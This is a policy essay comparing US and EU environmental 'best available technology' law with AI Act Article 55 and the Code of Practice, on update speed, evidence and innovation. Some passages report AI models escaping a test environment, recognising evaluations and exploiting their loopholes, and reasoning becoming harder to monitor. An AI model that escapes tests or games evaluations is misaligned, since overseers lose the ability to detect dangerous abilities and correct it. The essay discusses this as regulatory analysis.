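EPA began studying the problem in 2005, proposed new limits in 2013 and received more than 200,000 comments. It issued the final rule in November 2015, 33 years after the previous one. By then, power plants produced about 30 percent of the toxic pollution that regulated industries discharged into surface waters. Water permits usually last five years, so a plant could have renewed its permit six times without any change in the national limits.

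The 2015 rule required modern treatment for most wastewater but kept ponds as the "best available technology" for "legacy" wastewater, which plants had produced before a certain date, and for leachate, the liquid that seeps out of landfills and ponds containing coal ash. Environmental groups sued, and a federal appeals court struck down both provisions. *Southwestern Electric Power Company v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Duncan, 2019), the court's opinion, likened EPA's choice to Apple unveiling a new computer that turned out to be a Commodore 64. The court held that EPA could not simply reuse the "best practicable" limit for leachate, because Congress intended the "best available" stage to be stricter.

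By that time EPA had delayed parts of the rule. It announced the first delay in 2017, after a change of president, and in 2020 it revised the treatment requirements for scrubber water and for water that carries ash from the bottom of boilers. Most plants had until the end of 2025 to comply. After another change of president, EPA began work on a stricter rule in 2021 and finished it in 2024. The new rule required plants to stop discharging scrubber water, bottom-ash water and most leachate by the end of 2029.

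In December 2025, under a third administration, EPA moved that deadline to the end of 2034. EPA (2025) cited rising demand for electricity, partly from AI data centres. The limits from 2020 kept their original deadline, so scrubber water remained regulated despite the delay. In May 2026, EPA also proposed easing the rule for leachate that escapes into the ground. It said the 2024 rule had left out the cost of capturing and pumping this leachate, and estimated that the change would save between $446 million and $1.09 billion a year. EPA told a court it expected to issue the final version by the end of 2026.

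If the 2034 deadline holds, these discharges will end 52 years after the settling-pond rule. The words "best available" stayed in the statute throughout, but plants had to meet the numbers in EPA's regulations, and those numbers changed only when EPA completed a new rule. Each new rule also brought lawsuits, and the next administration could try to reverse it.

Article 55 of the AI Act sets no numeric limits, so a provider's duty can become stricter without a new regulation. The disadvantage is that the AI Office has to show what the state of the art was before it can enforce the duty, while EPA only has to compare a discharge with a published limit.

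### The timetable for AI

The Code sets much shorter intervals than environmental law and places the most frequent duties on providers. The table also includes the reviews of the AI Act listed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law.

| Text under review | Regular interval | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| EU BAT reference document | Eight years as a target, plus four to update permits | Commission, then permit authorities |
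| US standard for a hazardous air pollutant | At least every eight years | EPA |
| US wastewater limits | At least every five years | EPA |
| AI Act as a whole | By August 2029, then every four years | Commission |
| AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year | Commission |
| Code of Practice | At least every two years | AI Office |
| Provider's safety framework | At least every 12 months | Provider |
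| Model Report on a provider's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions | Provider |

Under Measure 1.3, a provider assessing its framework checks whether its procedures suit its models, including the way it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the framework and, if not, why. It must then update the framework without undue delay and publish or keep a changelog with the new version.

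Some events require an earlier assessment, such as a major change in how the provider develops models or a serious incident that suggests the provider's own risks are unacceptable. The incident may involve another company's similar model, so competitors with similar models may have had to reassess their frameworks when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July 2026.

Even a yearly assessment is slow compared with the pace of releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. In 2026 Anthropic followed with Fable 5 and OpenAI with GPT-6 Astra. A company can release three models between two framework assessments, and more than six between two reviews of the Code.

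The Code partly solves this problem by requiring a full risk assessment before each new model goes on the market. Providers that frequently release models must therefore frequently check whether their tests are still state of the art, though they may reuse earlier work that remains appropriate. The six-monthly Model Report does less to keep methods current. A provider can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed, or if a more capable model is due within a month.

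The triggers also work better for tests than for mitigations. If a competitor publishes a better test, Larkfield may have to revisit its conclusion that the risk is acceptable. But that conclusion may be just as sound after a competitor publishes a better filter, so Larkfield can keep its old filter without reconsidering it until the next framework assessment or new model.

Changing the Code itself takes longer. The AI Office may propose an update in response to new technology or new risks, and the European Commission will then invite signatories to sign the new text. A company that finds it too strict can refuse, and signatories may leave the Code at any time. The AI Office therefore has a reason to avoid changes that would drive companies away, even if the state of the art has advanced.

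### Late standards and a postponed law

Drafting the Code took 11 months, with more than 1,000 participants. Europe's technical standards for high-risk AI systems have taken far longer. The responsible committee, run by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, first met in June 2021. The Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The committee missed that date, which had no automatic consequences. Pouget and colleagues report that by May 2025 the committee expected to finish most of the standards only after the high-risk rules took effect in August 2026.

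The procedure causes part of the delay. Unpaid experts draft each standard and must reach consensus. National standards bodies then submit comments, which often conflict, and vote on the final draft. A committee can save time by dropping a controversial passage, but the finished standard may then not cover everything the Commission asked for.

The EU eventually moved the legal deadline instead. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That was six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. They now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay is meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before they have to comply.

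The postponement is fair to companies, which would otherwise have had to guess what the law required, but it means that a late standard can delay the duty it was supposed to explain. Some of the experts who draft the standards work for companies that will have to follow them, so their employers can benefit from slow progress even if nobody delays on purpose. The postponement did not affect Article 55, which already applied and for which the Code was available.

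### Older plants and older models

Lawmakers often exempt existing plants from new standards or hold them to weaker ones. Adding equipment to an old plant usually costs more than designing it into a new one, and owners object to paying for changes to a plant that was legal when they built it. US air law, for example, requires the best available control technology only for large new plants and major changes to old ones.

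The exemption can keep old plants running. Suppose that for each unit of electricity, an old plant emits 10 units of pollution and costs $30 to run. A new plant without special controls would emit 6 units and cost $27, including construction, so the owner would replace the old one. If the law requires controls that cut the new plant's emissions to 1 unit but raise its cost to $35, the owner keeps the old plant and emissions stay at 10. The strict rule for new plants then causes more pollution than no rule would, at least until the old plant wears out.

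A lawmaker can limit this effect by exempting only plants that agree to close. EPA's 2024 wastewater rule lets power plants stay under older standards if they stop burning coal by the end of 2034. Owners originally had to declare their plans by the end of 2025. The December 2025 rule extended that deadline to the end of 2031, so owners can now put off choosing between closure and new equipment.

Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems already on the market when their rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The 2026 postponement also moved the cut-off for this exemption, so a private company's recruitment software launched in November 2027 can escape the high-risk rules for as long as its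 design stays much the same. As with old power plants, the provider has a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make the product safer.

For AI models, the case for exempting old products from a new standard depends on how the developer releases them. A developer that runs several models on its own servers can often put a new filter in front of all of them, which costs much less than rebuilding a power plant. It can also retire an old model. It can do neither with copies that people have already downloaded.

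Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a provider can compare a new model with an older "safe reference model". If the new model is similarly safe or safer, the provider may skip some work, including outside evaluation and the six-monthly report. A reference model must normally have been through the Code's full risk assessment, but a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without one.

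Samwald and colleagues attach several conditions. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The new model must not create any materially different risk scenario. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant state-of-the-art benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. The provider must also allow a margin for uncertainty.

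These conditions prevent a company from using an old model to excuse a much more capable new one. But nobody may have tested the old model thoroughly. Better tools or retraining could reveal abilities that its developer missed in 2024, and a new model with the same hidden abilities would look equally safe on the benchmarks. If the old model loses its status as a reference model, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. The new model can stay on the market during that time.

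### Ways to update faster

Legislators could give each technical requirement an expiry date. The law also needs a fallback in case a requirement lapses and nothing replaces it. Congress provided one for hazardous air pollutants by requiring permit authorities to set limits plant by plant if EPA missed its deadline for a category of plants. The AI Office could approve a test for biological-weapons risks for 12 months. After that, a provider that still wanted to use the test would have to show that the test was still state of the art.

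A rule could also tighten automatically, for example by requiring every filter to match the average score of the previous year's best three. If those three stopped 97, 95 and 93 of every 100 attacks, the next year's requirement would be 95. Simply carrying that number forward would work badly for AI, because attacks improve too. The same filters might stop only 80 of every 100 new attacks, making a requirement of 95 impossible to meet. The regulator would have to retest the best filters against each new set of attacks before setting the requirement.

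Interim guidance is quicker than a new standard. Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt "common specifications", technical rules that apply until a standard is ready, although by July 2025 it had announced no plan to use this power. The AI Office can also issue guidance on the Act. Recital (i) of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with that guidance, so the office can clarify what counts as an adequate test without asking them to sign a new text. It can't use guidance to add duties to the Act.

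Eder and colleagues propose a public register of state-of-the-art measures. If each entry had a date, the register could also make it clearer to providers what is required of them and reduce the risk that they are judged by later standards. The AI Office could judge a release by the entries in force on the release date, and give providers a fixed period, such as three months, to respond to a new entry. The office would need enough staff to keep the register current, because a provider could defend an outdated test by pointing to an old entry.

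## What if nobody can show that a technique works?

A register of state-of-the-art measures helps only if somebody can tell which measures work. US air law has faced this problem since 1970. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act requires EPA to set limits for new factories and power stations based on the best system of emission reduction that it finds "adequately demonstrated", taking cost into account. Courts have had to decide how much proof that phrase requires.

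### The cement and car cases

In 1971 EPA limited the dust from new cement kilns to 0.30 pounds per ton of raw material. Its main evidence was a test at one plant in Pennsylvania, where a kiln with fabric filters had emitted 0.20 pounds. Cement manufacturers sued, and in *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that existing plants must already be able to meet the limit. The statute is about new plants, so EPA may project what those plants will be able to do. The technology need not be in routine use anywhere, but it can't be purely theoretical or experimental, and EPA may not base its projection on a "crystal ball". EPA has more room to project if companies have years to prepare, but it had little here because the cement limit applied immediately.

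The judges still sent the limit back to EPA, because its evidence had several gaps. EPA had given no margin of error for its single test at a Pennsylvania plant. That plant mixed its ingredients dry, while most American plants mixed them with water. It had also slowed production because its filter was too small, but new plants would have to pass their tests at full output. At a second plant, in Oregon, EPA's contractor took no samples during interruptions in production, which leaking filter bags had partly caused. An engineer consulted by a manufacturer recalculated the Pennsylvania result as about 0.40 pounds, twice EPA's figure and above the limit. The judges didn't claim to know whether the engineer was right, but they faulted EPA for not replying to the recalculation.

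EPA could have won without a test. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the agency could properly have extrapolated from existing data and added testimony from experts and equipment vendors, as long as it gave reasons and responded to comments. EPA reconsidered the disputed points, and the court upheld the standards two years later, according to a law reporter's summary, ELR's *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

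Carmakers had won a similar ruling earlier in 1973. Congress had ordered a 90 percent cut in two exhaust pollutants, but a company could get a year's delay if it showed, among other conditions, that effective technology was not available. EPA refused the delay because it predicted that the technology would be ready. ELR's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) reports that the court thought the companies had the better evidence. The court did not order the delay but told EPA to reconsider. LexPlug's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* summarises the rule as requiring an agency that relies on a prediction to show how reliable its method is. The agency needs a particularly strong case if it departs from expert findings, or if wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one.

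Under *Essex Chem. Corp. v. Ruckelshaus*, also from 1973, the technology must be demonstrated, but the limit need only be achievable. EPA can therefore set a limit that no plant has yet met if it can explain how a known technology would meet it.

### The dispute over carbon capture

In 2024 EPA based new emission limits for power plants on equipment that captures 90 percent of the carbon dioxide in flue gas, for storage underground. According to the electricity supplier AMP (2025), existing coal plants had to reach 90 percent capture by 2032 or burn 40 percent natural gas by 2030, and new gas plants that run most of the time had to install capture equipment by 2032. After a change of president, EPA (2025) proposed to repeal the limits.

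Two environmental groups, CATF and NRDC (2025), argued that 90 percent carbon capture was adequately demonstrated. They cited slipstream tests, in which engineers divert some of a plant's flue gas through a capture unit, and called such tests routine. They also cited the record of scaling up capture equipment, projects that had coped with varied conditions, and recent announcements. The Iowa Attorney General (2025), writing for a group of states, replied that capture had not been adequately demonstrated and cost too much.

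A slipstream test can show that the chemistry works on real flue gas, but not that a whole plant will capture 90 percent all year at a bearable cost, or that manufacturers can build enough equipment by 2032. The two sides could accept the same test results and still disagree about what the law requires someone to show. EPA (2026) justified its repeal on the broader ground that the technology was not available "at the scale and pace required".

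EPA signed the partial repeal on 14 September 2026. The repeal has an effective date of 16 November and rests on a new evaluation of the best system, according to *Partial Repeal of the Carbon Pollution Standards*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Environmental and health groups sued within days (Gopal, 2026, *Environmental and Public Health Groups Sue Over the Trump EPA’s Latest Attempt*). States and cities also sued on 1 October, and the court had not ruled by early November (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

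The repeal left some older limits in place, including one for new coal plants that assumes partial carbon capture. EPA has proposed removing these too, arguing that Congress never authorised it to regulate power stations' emissions to address climate change. That argument doesn't depend on how well the equipment works. EPA reached opposite conclusions about the technology itself within two and a half years, under two administrations.

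The table sets out how courts and agencies have treated different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A purely theoretical or experimental method | Not enough |
| One test at a well-controlled plant | Not enough for the cement limit without a margin of error and answers to critics |
| Extrapolation from existing data, with expert and vendor testimony | Acceptable if the agency gives reasons and responds to comments |
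| An agency's own prediction | Acceptable only if the agency shows that its method is reliable |
| Tests on part of a plant's flue gas | In dispute over carbon capture |
| Plants abroad | EPA's draft permit manual and the EU's definition of "available" both allow for them |

### Why AI techniques are harder to prove

If two engineers disagree about how much a cement kiln emits, they can measure again with a meter in the chimney. Nobody can measure how many biological attacks a filter on an AI model prevents, because such attacks are very rare. Suppose a filter cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. The chance of getting through ten years without an attack then rises only from 82 percent to 90 percent. Ten peaceful years are nearly as likely with no filter, so a regulator can learn very little from them about whether the filter works.

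A safety technique's drawbacks are much easier to measure than its benefits. A developer can count the harmless biology questions its filter refuses and knows how much the filter adds to its computing bill. A regulator that considers only what it can measure will therefore tend to reject techniques whose main benefit is preventing a rare disaster.

Regulators have to use tests instead of counting attacks, and the tests are becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, and more often exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. The escape of OpenAI's models in July was an extreme case of the same problem. Unlike these models, a kiln can't detect an inspection and change how it runs, though its owner may slow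 it down for the day.

Attackers also adapt. Unlike dust, people who want forbidden answers look for weaknesses in a filter and share what they find. A filter usually scores higher against known attacks than against those people invent after studying it.

The evidence may not carry over to the next model either. The cement judges doubted that a test on a dry kiln proved anything about wet ones, and two AI models can differ more than two kilns. A filter that reads questions and answers might work on a new model with few changes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is less likely to keep working, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor. New models arrive every few months, so a study of a technique can be out of date before a regulator finishes reviewing it.

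### What reviews and expert surveys add

Bengio and colleagues call the policymaker's position an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Several companies acted without conclusive data in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Their decisions show that companies will add safeguards against an uncertain danger, but not that the safeguards work. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes risk management frameworks as still immature, with few quantitative benchmarks and significant gaps in the evidence.

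*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of managing AI risk, from planning to mitigation. It finds no stable scientific consensus and sorts the unsolved problems by cause. Some arise because researchers disagree about what works, some because AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, and others because organisations don't do what people agree they should.

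A legal duty is most useful for problems of this last kind, because the regulator can require what everybody already recommends. Where researchers disagree, the regulator would have to choose between their views. Misuse planning seems to involve both kinds of problem. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, and that methods for anticipating misuse are immature. A regulator could require the list now, but would struggle to say what makes a list good enough. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that an area may have few listed problems only because researchers have barely studied it.

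If experiments can't settle whether a measure works, a regulator can survey experts on how likely it is to work. Eder and colleagues accept such surveys as evidence in their memo. A survey can identify the measures most worth testing and practical obstacles that researchers have overlooked, but it can't supply new observations. If 50 experts all rely only on the same study of a filter, their agreement still rests on one piece of evidence. The people who know most about an unreleased safeguard may also have a conflict of interest, since they often work for the company that built it.

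An average can also hide disagreement. If 100 experts give a measure an average 40 percent chance of working, they may all have said 40 percent, in which case nobody knows and only an experiment would help. Or 40 may have been certain that it works and 60 certain that it doesn't. Some of them may have seen a decisive result, so the regulator should ask for their evidence before paying for a trial. Anyone surveying experts should therefore publish the spread of answers and the reasons behind them. They should also ask for checkable predictions, such as how many of 100 new attacks will get past a filter, so that the regulator learns whose judgement to trust.

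Expert opinion can also affect who has to give reasons for a decision. Under the car emissions law, EPA had to consider the findings of a National Academy of Sciences study before it could grant a delay. The AI Office could similarly consider the findings of a good survey, and depart from them only with written reasons.

### Trial or mandate?

Suppose a safety measure costs €3 million a year and has a 40 percent chance of working. If it works, it halves an expected yearly loss of €20 million, which saves €10 million a year. The regulator is planning for five years and has three options. It can require the measure permanently. It can run a one-year trial that costs €0.5 million, and require the measure only if the trial succeeds. Or it can issue a provisional mandate, which requires the measure now and lapses after a year if the measure turns out not to work.

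| Policy | Year 1 | Years 2 to 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent mandate | 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 5 |
| Trial, then a mandate if the measure works | −0.5 | 0.4 × 4 × (10 − 3) = 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Provisional mandate | 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 | 0.4 × 4 × (10 − 3) = 11.2 | 12.2 |

Both policies that reveal whether the measure works do much better than the permanent mandate, which has a 60 percent chance of wasting 3 every year. The provisional mandate does better than the trial because it provides some expected protection in the first year.

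The calculation assumes that the trial and the provisional mandate both give a correct answer after a year, and that the regulator acts on it. It also assumes that a working measure keeps working, that a useless one does no harm beyond its cost, and that later years count as much as earlier ones. The ranking depends on the figures and on several of these assumptions.

| Change | Effect on the ranking |
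|---|---|
| The measure has less than a 25 percent chance of working | The trial beats the provisional mandate |
| Introducing the measure costs a further 2.5 or more, once | The trial at least equals the provisional mandate |
| The regulator has more than a 21 percent chance of keeping a mandate that has proved useless | The trial beats the provisional mandate |
| The provisional mandate has less than a 79 percent chance of revealing the answer | The trial beats the provisional mandate |
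| Neither policy reveals the answer | Both mandates yield 5 and the trial 3.5 |
| The expected yearly loss is above 48.5 | The permanent mandate beats the trial, and the provisional mandate is still best |

In the fourth and fifth rows, a regulator that gets no answer requires the measure anyway, because its expected benefit is greater than its cost.

For AI, it is doubtful that a year of use will reveal the answer. An expected loss of 20 million could mean a 0.2 percent yearly chance of a loss of 10 billion, and no regulator could tell after one year whether the filter had reduced that chance to 0.1 percent. A provisional mandate would therefore have to produce other evidence, such as records of blocked attempts and the results of new attacks by outside testers. Without it, the regulator would have no better reason to end the mandate than it had to begin it, and the mandate could in effect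 become permanent.

### Requiring measures on incomplete evidence

A regulator could impose stronger duties where the evidence is stronger. If independent testers had shown that a filter worked on several models, against attacks devised after the filter's design was final, every developer would have to match its performance. If only the inventor's tests supported the filter, developers would have to use it for the most serious risks or explain why they hadn't. If the case for it was only theoretical, nobody would have to use it, but the regulator could pay for a trial. The EU's separate treatment of "emerging techniques" for industrial plants is a simple version of this approach.

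Grading the evidence favors older methods, which researchers have had more time to study, and companies that can afford to commission studies. A good new filter could spend a year in a lower grade while developers met their legal duty by using a worse one. Grades would also have to lapse, or at least drop, when a new model differed from those tested in ways that might affect the result.

Provisional listing is quicker. The AI Office could add a promising filter to a register for 12 months and remove it unless the evidence improved. But the companies that run the filter would hold most of the evidence, and a company that disliked the cost could let the listing lapse by withholding what it knew. If the filter stayed on the register by default, a useless requirement could survive for years because nobody had bothered to show that the filter didn't work. The AI Office could instead let the listing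 lapse after 12 months except for companies that had withheld their data. Withholding data would then count against a company, much as silence counts against an applicant that wants to use a weaker technology under the top-down method for US air permits.

The law could also require developers only to collect evidence. They would record attempts to get round their safeguards, report near misses and give outside testers access. Regulators could combine records from different companies, which would help because one company may see only a handful of serious attempts a year. They could also ask a developer to compare an old filter with a new one by running each on a random share of its traffic, so that no user went without protection. But most recorded attempts would probably come from amateurs and curious people, so the evidence would be good on common attacks and poor on the rare, skilled attackers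 who worry regulators most.

Another approach is for the law to require tests before it requires mitigations. The Code of Practice tends toward this, with stricter wording for tests than for mitigations. Tests are techniques too and may not work, but a test can be worth running even if it shows that a safeguard is useless, because the regulator can then stop requiring that safeguard.

In the cement case, EPA also wanted inspectors to judge by eye whether smoke blocked more than 10 percent of the light. The manufacturers pointed to an experiment in which six trained inspectors looked at a plume that blocked no light. According to the D.C. Circuit, all six saw some opacity and three put it above 20 percent. The judges did not treat this as decisive, but they told EPA to show that inspectors could judge 10 percent with reasonable accuracy. Researchers could check AI testers in a similar way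 by training a harmless hidden ability into a copy of a model and seeing whether the testers found it. If they missed it, a developer's report that its model lacked a dangerous ability would be much less credible. Finding the ability would prove less than missing it, because a deliberately planted ability may be easier to find than a naturally occurring one.

### Precaution and false confidence

The argument for requiring unproven measures is that an unnecessary requirement is easier to reverse than the harm it was meant to prevent. An unnecessary filter wastes money and annoys users, but the regulator can withdraw it, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. Demanding proof first also gives the companies that hold the evidence a reason to produce it slowly. In the US, a demand for proof held up standards for hazardous air pollutants until 1990.

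If the expected yearly loss in the example were 60 instead of 20, the permanent mandate would yield 45 and the trial 42.7, because a year without protection would do more harm than the trial's information could offset. The provisional mandate would yield 52.2, so even a regulator that feared a disaster would do better to make the requirement temporary, provided that it could learn something during the year.

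Critics of such mandates worry about false confidence. A developer that has installed the required filter may release a model it would otherwise have held back, or cut the staff who look for other problems. The public may assume that the government has dealt with the danger. Officials who required the filter may be reluctant to admit that it doesn't work. If false confidence raises the expected yearly loss with a useless filter from 20 to 22.5, the provisional mandate loses its lead over the trial. A smaller rise, of about 1.7 a year, would eliminate the permanent mandate's entire gain of 5.

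This objection is serious, but it applies mainly to what developers do after they install the filter. The law could require a developer to run an unproven safeguard without letting it count the safeguard as a reason to release the model. Larkfield, for example, would have to use a provisionally listed filter, but would assess the risk of a biological attack as if the filter weren't there. It could count the filter once independent testers had shown that it worked on Larkfield's own model. Larkfield might have to delay a useful product even though its filter was good, but the risk of delay would give it a strong reason to give the testers access.

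## Does the duty encourage or discourage better safety methods?

A duty to use the best available technique may give a developer little reason to invent a better one once its methods satisfy the law. If the developer reveals a safer but costlier method, the regulator may require it to use that method, a danger economists call the ratchet effect. But an inventor can also profit from a stricter rule, because competitors may have to buy its method or bear higher costs of their own.

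### When a firm would publish

Suppose that a firm has found a safer but costlier technique, which it would use only if the law required it. The firm gains by publishing if

p × G + H > p × C

Here *p* is the chance that the regulator will require the technique after the firm publishes it. *G* is what the firm would then gain from its competitors, through licence fees or customers who switch. *C* is the firm's extra cost of using the technique, and *H* is what the firm expects to lose by staying silent, such as a fine if a whistleblower reports the firm.

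Larkfield, the invented company from earlier sections, has developed a filter that stops more attacks than any other. Running it would cost €2 million a year for five years, or €10 million in all. Larkfield estimates a 50 percent chance that the AI Office would treat the filter as state of the art if the company published it. Competitors could copy it freely, but their higher costs would bring Larkfield €2 million of extra business. If nobody would find out that it had withheld the filter, Larkfield would keep quiet, because publishing has an expected gain of €1 million and an expected cost of €5 million. If it had a patent and four competitors would each pay €3 million to use the filter, the expected gain would be €7 million, and Larkfield would publish.

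The risk of exposure can also change the decision. If Larkfield has no patent but faces a 25 percent chance of a €20 million fine for hiding the filter, *H* is €5 million. Publishing is then worth €6 million and costs €5 million. But if there were a 90 percent chance that the AI Office would require the filter, publishing would be worth €6.8 million and cost €9 million, so Larkfield would hide it. A regulator that quickly requires every improvement may therefore hear about fewer of them.

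The argument applies less to companies that sell safeguards but develop no models. They don't bear the cost of using the filters they sell, so they want the regulator to require those filters. The argument also doesn't apply to methods that make compliance cheaper, because a developer benefits from using such a method even if no one else knows about it. We should therefore expect the duty to encourage cheaper compliance and better products from suppliers more than it encourages costly improvements by developers.

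### Ackerman and Stewart against Latin

The law professors Ackerman and Stewart, in *Reforming Environmental Law*, attacked best-technology rules in 1985 and restated their case in 1988. They accepted that such rules can spread established technology, but argued that the rules offer little reward for developing anything better and may discourage it. They had four other complaints:

- Uniform rules ignore differences between plants in the cost of reducing pollution, and differences between places in the harm it does.
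- New plants and profitable industries face stricter requirements, which discourages investment.
- Officials have to settle complex engineering questions for each industry, and companies often find it cheaper to sue than to comply.
- Agencies spend their effort on whichever pollutants they happened to address first, even if others turn out to be worse.

Their evidence was mostly about cost. It included 12 studies of air pollution, which did not measure invention. Seven found traditional regulation more than four times as expensive as the cheapest solution, four found it about 75 percent more expensive, and one found a difference of 7 percent.

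Ackerman and Stewart wanted the government to auction pollution permits that companies could trade. If one plant can remove a ton of pollution for $100 and another for $500, the second can pay the first to do it. A company that invents a better method can sell the permits it no longer needs, so it gains from every further reduction.

Latin (1985) defended uniform standards in *Ideal versus Real Regulatory Efficiency*. The article appeared before his opponents' article in the same volume of the *Stanford Law Review*, so it was more a rival case than a reply. According to his opponents' summary, Latin argued that trading would place administrative demands on agencies that they could not meet, and that the existing system, however expensive, produces real environmental improvements that reform could jeopardise.

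Ackerman and Stewart answered that agencies would have less to do. They would add up the pollution that existing permits allow, run the auctions, register trades and penalise companies that exceeded their permits, but would no longer have to study every industry's technology. They also doubted that the existing system worked as well as its defenders believed. Government auditors had found that 200 of 921 large air polluters officially in compliance were breaking their permits. Wagner later defended uniform rules in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*, choosing them as her favourite innovation in environmental law while acknowledging that the choice was unpopular.

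Permit trading has a more basic problem for AI than the difficulty of administering it. Removing a ton of sulphur dioxide at one power station can offset a ton emitted at another, but a filter on one AI model doesn't make up for a missing filter on another, because a person whom the first model refuses to help can try the second. A developer that bought permits instead of running a filter would therefore still allow the misuse that the duty is meant to prevent.

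### What happened to scrubbers

The history of sulphur dioxide scrubbers at power stations is the best evidence on these arguments. London power stations used them from 1926, but in 1971 only three commercial units were operating at American power plants.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, identified 2,681 US patents on sulphur dioxide control filed between 1887 and 1997. Inventors filed at most four a year before 1970, when Congress required national air standards, and at least 76 a year afterwards. The government had funded research since the 1950s, but its spending explained only 4 percent of the variation in patents. Laws, together with one bill that inventors expected to pass, explained 39 percent. Among 1,237 more relevant patents, they explained 64 percent. These percentages may overstate the laws' effect, because the researchers had to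 judge when inventors were responding to each one.

Strict rules also changed what people invented. In 1979 EPA required new coal plants to remove 70 to 90 percent of their sulphur dioxide. Methods of cleaning coal before burning it removed less than 30 percent, and patents on them fell sharply. *Using Regulation to Change the Market for Innovation* (Ashford, Ayers and Stone, 1985) distinguishes innovation from diffusion, the spread of existing technology. Its ten case studies suggest that only fairly strict rules produce the more ambitious kinds of innovation.

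Once plants had to run scrubbers, their operators learned to do it more cheaply. Operating costs fell 17 percent each time the total electricity generated by plants with scrubbers doubled. The capital cost of a new scrubber halved over about 20 years. By 1989, before emissions trading, the best models removed 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the history does not support the view that trading produces more innovation than traditional rules.

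In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) examined 180 scrubbers that American plants brought into service between 1973 and 1997 and reached a different conclusion. Under the 1979 rule, 44 percent of new scrubbers removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide, and only 17 percent removed more. The 1990 Act replaced the scrubber requirement with tradable permits, and 73 percent of the scrubbers installed under the Act removed at least 95 percent.

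Popp estimated that a typical year's patents from 1979 to 1991 raised the removal rate of new scrubbers by only 0.02 percentage points, compared with 1.58 points for a year's patents from 1992 to 1997. Each of the earlier patents did reduce costs, by about $4,000 a year at a plant that spent $3 million a year running its scrubber. The number of patents did not rise after 1990, but more of inventors' work led to cleaner air.

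Both studies can be right, because Taylor and colleagues followed what the technology could do while Popp studied what plants bought. A plant that had to remove 90 percent had no reason to pay for 95. Popp tested whether the older patents had needed more time to spread, but they had almost no effect even when he allowed 17 years for their influence to peak. His comparison is limited because only 26 of the scrubbers belong to the trading period. Trading also may not explain the whole difference, since the 1990 Act gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90 percent. Popp mentions the ratchet effect but does not test it, so his results show that firms stop at a fixed requirement, not that they hide better methods.

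Controls on nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations, followed a similar pattern. Hounshell, who also worked on the scrubber study, and colleagues found that innovation in Japan, Germany and the United States came only after strict rules. Popp found that inventors respond to their own country's rules but not to foreign ones, though American inventors built on earlier foreign patents. American AI developers may still respond to the AI Act, since they have to comply with it to sell in Europe.

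### Technology forcing

A regulator can also set a requirement that existing techniques can't meet, so that firms must invent new ones. This is called technology forcing. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compare two American attempts, an airbag mandate of 1969 and the car emission targets of 1970. They argue that how regulators implement such a policy strongly affects which technologies companies develop and how widely those technologies spread.

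The car targets at issue in the *International Harvester* case were 90 percent cuts in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from 1975 models. EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) names five companies that applied for a delay, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. After the court ruling, EPA granted them a one-year delay but set interim limits. Almost all carmakers then fitted their 1975 models with catalysts that clean up both pollutants. When stricter standards took effect around 1980, carmakers adopted three-way converters, which also reduce nitrogen oxides.

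The industry therefore developed and installed equipment it did not have in 1970, though later than Congress had ordered. Suppliers did much of the inventing, and catalyst manufacturers led the work on the three-way converter. As with scrubbers, companies other than those that had to comply could invent the equipment. But the possibility of a delay gave carmakers a reason to avoid making rapid progress, or at least to avoid publicizing it.

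A technology-forcing rule for AI might require every filter to stop 99.9 percent of attacks by a set date. But unless the test attacks stayed realistic, developers would put their effort into passing the test.

### Recital (f) and equivalent methods

The Code of Practice allows for new methods. In recital (f) of its safety chapter, signatories recognise that a provider may achieve "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means". If the alternative is also more efficient, it should count as advancing the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. Samwald and colleagues count targeted methods among these advances, such as a safeguard against biological weapons that does not unduly reduce a model's usefulness in medicine. A filter that blocked questions about pathogens but not anatomy would fit this description.

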